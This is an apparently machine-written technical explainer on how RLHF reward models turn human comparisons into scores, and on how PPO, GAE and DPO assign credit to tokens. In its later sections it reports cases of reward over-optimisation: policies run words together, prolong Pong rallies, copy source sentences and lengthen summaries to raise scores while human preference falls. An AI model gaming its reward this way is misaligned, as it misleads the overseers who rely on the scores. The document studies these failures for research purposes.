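# Reward models trained on human ratings: one score per answer, credit for single tokens, and training without a reward model

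## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a score. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning uses their scores as rewards, adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits tasks such as summarisation, where most people can pick the better of two answers but few could write a formula for a good one.

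*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) trained models this way to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, and ChatGPT then made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

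The score applies to the complete answer, but training changes the probability of each token, the small pieces of text in which a language model writes. A training method therefore needs a way to determine how much each token contributed to the score. Researchers call this credit assignment, and methods differ a good deal in how they handle it.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which may be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At every step, the model takes in the prompt and the text so far and gives each token a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the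 text, and repeats the step until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, so the language model in training is also called a policy.

Take a prompt that asks for the capital of Australia, and two possible answers. Answer A is "The capital is Canberra ." and answer B is "The capital is Sydney ." Each has five tokens, counting the full stop and leaving out the end marker. Suppose, with invented figures, that the policy gives the tokens of answer A the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.99. Each figure is conditional on the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole answer is their product. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and π for the policy:

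π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

For answer A this comes to 0.41. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.3 where "Canberra" has 0.6, and nothing else changes, answer B comes to 0.20. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Answer A has a log-probability of −0.90, of which "Canberra" contributes −0.51. Any change in an answer's log-probability is exactly the sum of the changes at its tokens, but the human judgement of the answer does not break down by token.

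### Three stages of training

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text from the internet. Ouyang and colleagues trained it further in three stages, which became the standard method.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability of each next token in those answers. This stage doesn't have to work out which tokens deserve credit, because the written answer supplies a target for every token. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, which reinforcement learning will change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, and the policy should not drift far from it.

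Next, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts to provide training data for the reward model. Every ranking yields a comparison for each pair of answers it contains. The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. The data contains labellers' choices but no target scores, so training requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

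The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the scores. With r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's true score plus some random error, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is the logistic formula.

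Suppose the reward model scores answer A at +1 and answer B at −1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model predicts that people prefer A 88% of the time. Scores of 11 and 9 would give the same prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Real data is a little noisier than this example. Two people who each choose A with probability 0.88 would agree 79% of the time, while the InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time.

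To fit the scores, training minimises a loss, a measure of error averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

The loss for this comparison is 0.13 if the labeller chose Canberra and 2.13 if they chose Sydney. In the second case, training pulls the two scores together. Over many comparisons, the gap settles at the size that best matches how often people choose each kind of answer. Each comparison constrains the difference between two answers' total scores, and the loss has no term for any single token.

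In the last stage the policy writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human answers attached), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the policy. The aim is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), with π_ref for the reference model, and the number β sets its price.

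Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable on very different text, so a policy trained to maximize them may get worse while its score rises.

Unlike the score, which applies to the whole answer, the penalty can be broken down by token because it is a difference of log-probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, the policy has raised this to 0.6, and the two agree on every other token of answer A. With β at 0.1, the penalty reduces the answer's score of 1 by about 0.07, all of it from the fourth token, "Canberra".

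### From a score to an update

Neural networks are ordinarily trained by working backwards from the error through every calculation that produced it, which shows how to change each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). In RLHF, this method can't pass through the step where tokens are drawn at random. A trainer can't move "Sydney" one per cent of the way towards "Canberra" and see how the score changes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the objective is not differentiable because text is discrete, and that the standard recipe uses reinforcement learning for this reason.

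The policy gradient gets round the obstacle. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its score. The scores do not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the probabilities change when the parameters do. The gradient of a probability (written ∇, the direction in which the parameters must move to raise it fastest) equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns an impossible sum over every answer into an average that a sample of answers can estimate:

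∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The update then makes the answer more probable if the score is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the score. The reward model only has to supply that number. If there is a KL penalty, the usual implementation subtracts it from the score before the update.

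Since log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, the update is one too:

E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

The same score multiplies every term. When the policy writes answer A, the update raises the probability of "Canberra" and, with equal weight, of "The", "capital", "is" and the full stop. When the policy writes answer B, the score of −1 lowers the probability of all five tokens, although only "Sydney" is wrong.

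### The question of credit

A person comparing the two answers sees at once that only the fourth token matters, and the reward model may well have based its scores on that token. But the policy receives a single score of −1 for the whole answer, "The capital is Sydney .", so the training method has to determine how much of that score to assign to "Sydney" and how much to the other tokens.

Repeated sampling corrects part of this. If the policy writes A and B equally often, the pushes on "The", "capital" and "is" cancel, because those tokens stand in identical contexts and receive +1 as often as −1, while the pushes on "Canberra" and "Sydney" remain. The full stop is still credited wrongly, becoming a little more probable after "Canberra" and a little less probable after "Sydney". But real answers can run to hundreds of tokens, and a policy rarely writes two that differ in a single word, so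 the irrelevant pushes take many samples to average out. The plain policy gradient is therefore correct on average but noisy in any one batch, and the main argument for finer credit is that it reduces this noise.

The problem can be set up mathematically in two ways. The bandit formulation treats the whole answer as a single action that earns a single reward. It doesn't divide credit among tokens, although the update still reaches every token. The token-by-token formulation, or token-level MDP (Markov decision process), treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The common choice, written out in *S2T-RLHF* (2026), is a reward of zero at every token except the last, which receives the entire score. This is still a whole-answer, or sequence-level, reward. A token-level reward in the full sense would give each token its own score.

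In practice, training often mixes the two. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit, yet they apply the KL penalty at each token and train a critic, also called a value function, to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. The update can then replace the raw score with an advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. A sharp change in the prediction at one token would mark that token as the one that mattered, but this is only as reliable as the critic's predictions. According to *S2T-RLHF*, the one score feeds into the advantage of every token, so the advantages often share the same sign, especially when the critic is poor.

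Research on this problem has grown. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, covers 56 core methods. It sorts them by how they compute credit and by the level at which they assign it, from single tokens to whole agents working together.

### Dropping the reward model, dropping reinforcement learning

Training without reinforcement learning and training without a reward model are separate simplifications, though discussions of newer methods often treat them as one. A method can use either without the other.

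Rejection sampling uses the reward model without a policy gradient. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers with ordinary supervised learning. Lambert calls it the most basic RLHF technique.

*SP3O* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses neither a reward model nor a critic and learns directly from preferences between segments of behaviour. The paper tests it on simulated and robotic control problems and one language-model task. The algorithm needs fresh judgements throughout training, which limits it to settings where feedback is easy to get. A preference model could replace some of the human judges, but *SP3O* notes that this might bring back the problems of a reward model.

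Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also do without a reward model, in this case because a program can score the answers. For the question about Australia, a few lines of code could look for the word "Canberra" and return +1 if it appears and −1 if it doesn't. That score would still apply to the whole answer, so even a perfect checker would not determine how much credit each token should get.

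Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, drops both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning, and adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. The trained policy still defines a score, called the implicit reward, which can be calculated by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the reference model. In its basic form, DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, whereas the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF trains online, on answers the policy generates during training. Whether to train offline or online is a separate choice from whether to use a reward model, and it matters when experiments compare the methods, because a DPO model and an RLHF model may differ in the answers they trained on as well as in the rule that updated them.

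## From video clips to whole answers: why the reward model gives one score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought RLHF to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward model that gave a separate reward for every time step. When OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models two years later, they kept the human comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model, but their reward model gave each complete text a single score, as most reward models still do.

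### A reward for every time step

Raters in the 2017 experiments watched two video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The reward model took what the agent observed at one moment, o, and the action it chose, a, and returned a reward r(o, a). To train it, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula:

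P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ r(o, a) over clip 1 − Σ r(o, a) over clip 2 )

Raters never scored individual steps, but the trained reward model could score each step as it happened, and reinforcement learning used those rewards directly. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

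With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, as well as success itself, and so did some of the credit assignment.

Clip length was a compromise. Single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same results on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand what a short clip showed, so the team tried to choose the shortest clips for which judging time rose roughly in proportion to length.

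### One score for a complete text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the method to train GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise articles. Labellers read four complete texts and picked the best one. The reward model gave each text one number, r(x, y), instead of summing rewards over steps. Stiennon and colleagues kept this design for their Reddit summaries in 2020, and they specify in a footnote that the reward model gives rewards only for entire summaries, not at intermediate time steps. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in both papers, turns that score into an update for every token.

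The architecture is a small change to an ordinary language model. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an embedding or hidden state, that represents the text up to that point. There are 1,280 of them in Ziegler's model. Normally a final layer converts this list into probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, a linear head replaces that layer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

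score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀h₁₂₈₀ + constant

In these models, the hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's hidden state covers the whole answer. The reward model therefore computes the score from that hidden state, usually at the marker that ends the answer.

The head can produce a number at any other token too, but those numbers shouldn't be read as token-level rewards. The training loss applies only at the end marker, so training doesn't fit the earlier outputs to human judgements. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 summarisation system and, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, printed the reward model's output at every token of a summary. It was −4.99 at "GF" (girlfriend), −7.04 at "for", −1.83 at "alone" near the end, and 0.65 at the end marker. Across all their models, the outputs before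 the end marker were almost always negative, whatever the quality of the text.

For the same reason, an answer with no end marker has no defined score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which also discouraged the policy from running on. For current systems, Lambert similarly advises scoring an answer only at its end marker and penalising answers that hit the length limit, because truncated text gets unpredictable scores. Methods that score unfinished text to split the reward among tokens have to deal with the lack of such text in the training data.

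### Why whole-answer comparisons can't settle the split

One reason to give a single score is that quality often depends on the whole text. Stiennon's labellers rated some summaries for coverage, which is how much of the post's important information they included. If a summary leaves out the main point, the omission doesn't occur at any particular token. A sentence can also be fine on its own but contradict something three sentences earlier.

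It would still be possible to copy the 2017 design, with a reward for each token and the sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. But comparisons of whole answers constrain only the sums. Suppose that "The capital is Canberra ." has a total of +1 and the Sydney answer has −1. Here are two ways to split the +1:

| | The | capital | is | Canberra | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
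| Split 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Φ after this token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | |

Both splits predict that people choose Canberra 88% of the time, and both give the same training loss. Collecting the same comparison from another thousand people wouldn't separate them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this ambiguity more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They point out that when two reward functions produce the same preferences over complete sequences of actions, no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

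The last row of the table shows how to get from one split to the other. Attach any number Φ to each unfinished text, with zero at the start and at the end, and add the change in Φ to each token's reward:

new reward for token t = old reward for token t + Φ(text up to t) − Φ(text up to t − 1)

For "Canberra" this gives 1 + (−0.2) − 0.6 = 0.2. Over the whole answer, every Φ is added once and subtracted once, so the total stays at 1. This operation is called potential shaping, and researchers have known since 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

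*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that enough comparisons determine the total reward up to a constant, and that the best policy depends only on this total. With unlimited training, either way of splitting the total should therefore lead to the same policy, but the choice affects how quickly and steadily training gets there.

### Why games were easier

The short clips of 2017 avoided part of this ambiguity. A clip cut from the middle of a game starts and ends at arbitrary points, so the Φ terms do not cancel. The equivalent for text would be asking people to judge the fragment "The capital is", which totals 0 under the first split and 0.6 under the second. But answer fragments are often hard to judge, and even in the game Q*bert, short clips may have confused the raters.

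Clips also make the reward ambiguous. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best behaviour without changing the predicted preferences, if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. A positive constant, for example, would reward the agent for prolonging the episode. Christiano's tasks avoided this problem because the team had removed variable-length episodes for another reason. Comparisons of whole answers avoid it more naturally, since raters see the full length of each answer.

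The bigger advantage of games is that similar situations recur. The 2017 reward model used only the current observation and action (in Atari, the last four frames), so it gave the same reward whenever the same situation came up. This recurrence makes it possible to recover the reward for each step even from episode totals. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) treats each episode as an equation. Suppose one episode visits situation P twice and situation Q once, for a total of 5, while another visits P once and Q twice, for a total of 4. Together, the two totals give a reward of 2 for P and 1 for Q. With many noisy episodes, least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, estimates the rewards.

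The method needs a limited number of situations and actions, and its guarantees weaken as those numbers grow. In text, the situation is everything written so far. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible five-token answers, so nearly every new answer adds unknowns along with its one equation. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) notes that, in the worst case, recovering a whole-episode reward means trying every sequence, although real rewards often have a simpler structure, such as a sum. A neural network can still generalise between similar texts. It may learn from many examples that wrong city names lower the score, but comparing whole answers doesn't test whether it attributes the lower score to the right word.

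### Comparisons, ratings and degrees of preference

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute score, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues had also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. They tested both kinds of data with a simulated rater that made no mistakes. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

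Comparisons are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues each picked the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A compromise is to ask people how strongly they prefer the better answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on labels that run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better" in seven steps. Earlier methods had handled such labels by adding hand-picked margins to the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad's method learns a set of thresholds on the difference between the two scores, and the label depends on which thresholds the difference passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The Canberra answer leads by 2, and the chance that a labeller calls it simply "better" is

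σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35

The chance of "significantly better" is 0.27 and that of "slightly better" is 0.20.

On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, this method reduced a Llama-based reward model's errors from 433 to 282. The average margin on the pairs it got wrong fell from 3.827 to 0.501. The drop in margin should be read with caution, because each model has its own scale of scores and the new method includes a penalty that keeps that scale small. The Llama result was one of the method's best. The method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of base model and dataset.

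Strength labels indicate how large the gap between two answers' scores should be, but the reward model still outputs one number per answer. The same is true in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), where people put a whole episode into one of several graded categories. To collect information about the parts of an answer, researchers have to ask raters different questions, such as which sentence contains the mistake.

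### What the 2020 score captured, and what it missed

A single score can still respond to small details. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with as few changes as possible. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters gave the edited version a higher score 79.4% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 82.8% of the time. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the researchers instead swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing, the larger model gave the original a higher score in 97.2% of cases.

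In these tests, the score detected changes of a few words nearly as reliably as people did. The reward model must therefore contain much of the information needed for credit assignment, even though the score doesn't show it.

The same tests showed a bias towards longer summaries. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The trained policies also learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of comparisons. Credit for length is also hard to assign to particular tokens, because every extra token adds to it.

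Training against an imperfect score makes such errors worse. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on an earlier version of their reward model by weakening the KL penalty. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavier optimisation, even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. This is called over-optimisation.

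Huang and colleagues saw an extreme case in two of their one-billion-parameter runs. The policies from these runs earned higher rewards than those from the other runs, even with the KL penalty subtracted, but a GPT model that compared their summaries with human-written ones chose the policies' summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

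Rewards for single steps don't prevent this. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made for very long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helped because they covered the agent's newer behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh data also helped with summaries, where labellers preferred the policy trained with it 71% of the time. But new data can't fix a problem in the labellers' judgements. Some of Ziegler's labellers seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, and the policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

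### Reward models that write before they judge

Many newer reward models, called generative reward models, keep the language model's ability to write, unlike scalar models, which use a linear head. A generative model may just name the better answer, or it may write out its reasoning first. This seems to help most when judging requires working something out. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long answers, most scalar models reached only about 70% accuracy on mathematical reasoning, and generative models did better.

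Reinforcement learning usually needs a number, so researchers must convert the written verdict into one. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on varied preferences, does this in several ways, each of which produces one number per answer. One method takes the log-probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good. Another prompts the model for a whole number from 1 to 10 and records a 5 if three attempts fail to produce one. A third has the model rank four answers and gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

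These conversions can lose much of what the reasoning added. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained scalar and generative reward models on the same human preferences. The generative models were clearly better at ranking answers. But a policy trained with their verdict probabilities as rewards scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 30.5% for a policy trained with a scalar model. The gain was small partly because, once a generative model has written out its reasoning, the probability of its verdict is often close to 0 or 1, whether one answer is slightly better or much better.

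Wang's solution is to compare several of the policy's answers with each other, or with a few fixed reference answers, and use the number of wins as the reward. With the same reward model, counting wins among the policy's own answers raised the result to 36.4%. The gain came from a better reward for the whole answer, without any new information about individual tokens.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. A model writes an evaluation of each answer, and a linear head then produces a number at the point where a written score would appear. Training rewards evaluations that make the head's scores fit the human ranking. On held-out data, the rank correlation with human judgements (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) was 0.712, compared with 0.673 for a purely scalar model and 0.588 for a purely generative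 one.

Different tests may explain why the low generative result seems to conflict with Wang's. Wang used separate benchmarks, while Lee and colleagues tested on the same datasets that the training data came from. They say scalar models rely on superficial patterns, which can help the models on familiar datasets. On safety data, however, the scalar model did better than the hybrid.

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of judge models that compared two whole stories and named the better one. The policies learned from these verdicts through an online version of DPO, so the system didn't need scores. Judges that reasoned first agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight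 settings, policies trained by judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from that same reference judge. They also lost fewer rating points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges.

This doesn't prove that reasoning was the cause, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The reference judge was itself an immediate-answer model from the same family, which may have biased it towards stories from the immediate-answer side. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge model, it preferred those stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to settle the question. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive, a familiar problem. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line.

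## InstructGPT: how PPO turns one score into updates for every token

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm its researchers had published in 2017 and which was already popular for games and simulated robots. PPO uses the critic's predictions to divide the reward model's single score among the tokens.

### The data and the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Each ranking of four to nine answers gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (memorised its training examples) within one pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because the reward model read each answer only once.

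To test how well reward models generalise, the team divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If their disagreements were random, even a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would have reached only about 84% accuracy.

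In results published in 2022, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. Part of this gain came from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated written answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model that had been through only that stage in 73.4% of comparisons.

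The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models sometimes fitted the data better, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the critic. The critic began as a copy of the reward model, so the one that assigned credit to the largest policy's tokens was about 29 times smaller than that policy.

### A reward at the end and a small cost at every token

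Although Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up "a bandit environment", PPO treats each token as an action with its own reward:

reward at token t = −β · [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

This is the KL penalty for that token. The last token also earns the reward model's score.

The team set β at 0.02. Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each, and training has moved the policy's probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. When the policy writes "Canberra", the penalty is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. When it writes "Sydney", the difference between the logarithms is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a bonus of about 0.014. The average is still a penalty, because the policy writes "Canberra" more often. These amounts can add up over a long answer, but they are tiny next to a score of −1, so the rest of the example leaves them out.

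Without the penalty, the rewards for "The capital is Sydney ." are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1. The full stop gets the −1 only because it comes last.

### How the critic divides the blame

Before each token, the critic predicts the total reward still to come. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between that prediction and a target. In the simplest version, the target is the reward that actually followed. The target is then −1 before every token of the Sydney answer and +1 before every token of the Canberra answer.

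The critic can learn to tell tokens apart because different answers share the same beginnings. "The capital is" leads to +1 three times in four and to −1 once in four, so the best prediction there is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. After "Sydney", the best prediction is −1. Suppose the critic has nearly learned this and predicts −0.9.

PPO compares each prediction with the next one. With V for the critic's prediction and r for the reward at a token:

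δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(text up to t) − V(text up to t − 1)

V is zero after the last token because there is nothing left to predict. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Ouyang and colleagues used no discount (γ = 1). Lambert says nearly all RLHF systems do the same, because the score is for the complete answer and there is no good reason to weaken its effect on the early tokens.

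In the example, δ is zero for the first three tokens. At "Sydney" it is −0.9 − 0.5 = −1.4, and at the full stop it is −1 − (−0.9) = −0.1. The critic's prediction dropped sharply at "Sydney", where the mistake was.

The remaining question is how much of this blame should reach earlier tokens. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) sets the amount with a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

advantage at token t = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

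| | The | capital | is | Sydney | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| δ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | −1.28 | −1.35 | −1.42 | −1.50 | −0.10 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 |

With λ at 0, nearly all the blame goes to "Sydney", the token a human reader would blame. With λ at 1, the predictions in between cancel out, and each advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction before that token. "The", "capital" and "is" then get as much blame as "Sydney". The full stop gets little blame under either setting, because the critic's prediction was already low by then.

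As with the plain policy gradient, the blame on the first three tokens averages out over many answers. Those tokens have an advantage of 0.5 in each Canberra answer, and the policy writes three Canberra answers for every Sydney answer. Setting λ to 1 is therefore correct on average but noisy. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default, which is almost the same as 1 in a five-token answer.

Setting λ to 0 removes the noise but makes the advantages depend entirely on the critic. Suppose the critic hasn't learned that "Sydney" is wrong and still predicts 0.5 after it. With λ at 0, the advantages become 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1.5, so only the full stop is penalized and the policy learns nothing about "Sydney". With λ at 1, all five tokens get −1.5, which is crude but does make "Sydney" less likely.

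The critic also affects credit when λ is 1. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantages of two neighbouring tokens then differ by exactly the change in the critic's prediction from one to the next. In the table, the advantages of "Sydney" and the full stop differ by −1.4 because the critic's prediction drops from 0.5 to −0.9.

### The clipped update

The policy gradient could now multiply each token's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability. PPO adds a limit on how far the policy can move before it writes new answers. It uses the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer:

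objective at token t = min( ρₜ · Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. "Sydney" had a probability of 0.25 when the policy wrote it, and its advantage is negative, so training lowers its probability. Once that probability falls below 0.20, the objective no longer changes with it, and this answer stops lowering it. If updates from other answers had instead raised it to 0.35, the clip would not apply and this answer would still lower it. Likewise, an answer stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by more than 20%.

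Each InstructGPT batch contained 512 answers, which the team split into eight groups of 64 for eight successive updates. The policy then generated a new batch. A full run used 256,000 answers, or 4,000 updates. At the first update of each batch, the policy hasn't changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and clipping can only have an effect from the second update on. Lambert notes that many teams now make only one update per batch, in which case clipping has no effect.

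Clipping can interfere with credit assignment. If a token starts with a probability of 1%, PPO stops pushing that probability up at about 1.2%, however large the token's advantage is. Lambert warns that this can hold back rare but important tokens, such as an unusual step that solves a problem.

The way a system averages token updates also affects each token's weight, but not its advantage. Some systems average within each answer and then across answers, so a token in a five-token answer counts twice as much as one in a ten-token answer. Others average over all the tokens in the batch, which gives every token equal weight but gives long answers more influence.

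PPO on its own made the InstructGPT models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data. The added training had little effect on labellers' preferences.

### Checking the critic against sampled continuations

Longer answers rarely share their beginnings as these two do, so the critic has to generalise from similar texts. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, researchers still debate how well it does this.

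*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested the critic directly. The policy can finish an answer many times from any point, and the average score of those continuations estimates the value that the critic is meant to predict. The researchers trained two language models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so there was no reward model. To test the critic, they sampled 256 continuations from each step of a solution, which puts the typical error of an estimate at 0.03 or less.

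Early in training, few of the critic's predictions for the larger model on the harder problems fell within 0.05 of these estimates, but the share later rose to about 65%. The critic sometimes gave high values to hopeless solutions and low values to promising ones. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

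The critic was also less accurate towards the end of a solution, where the outcome should be easier to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more.

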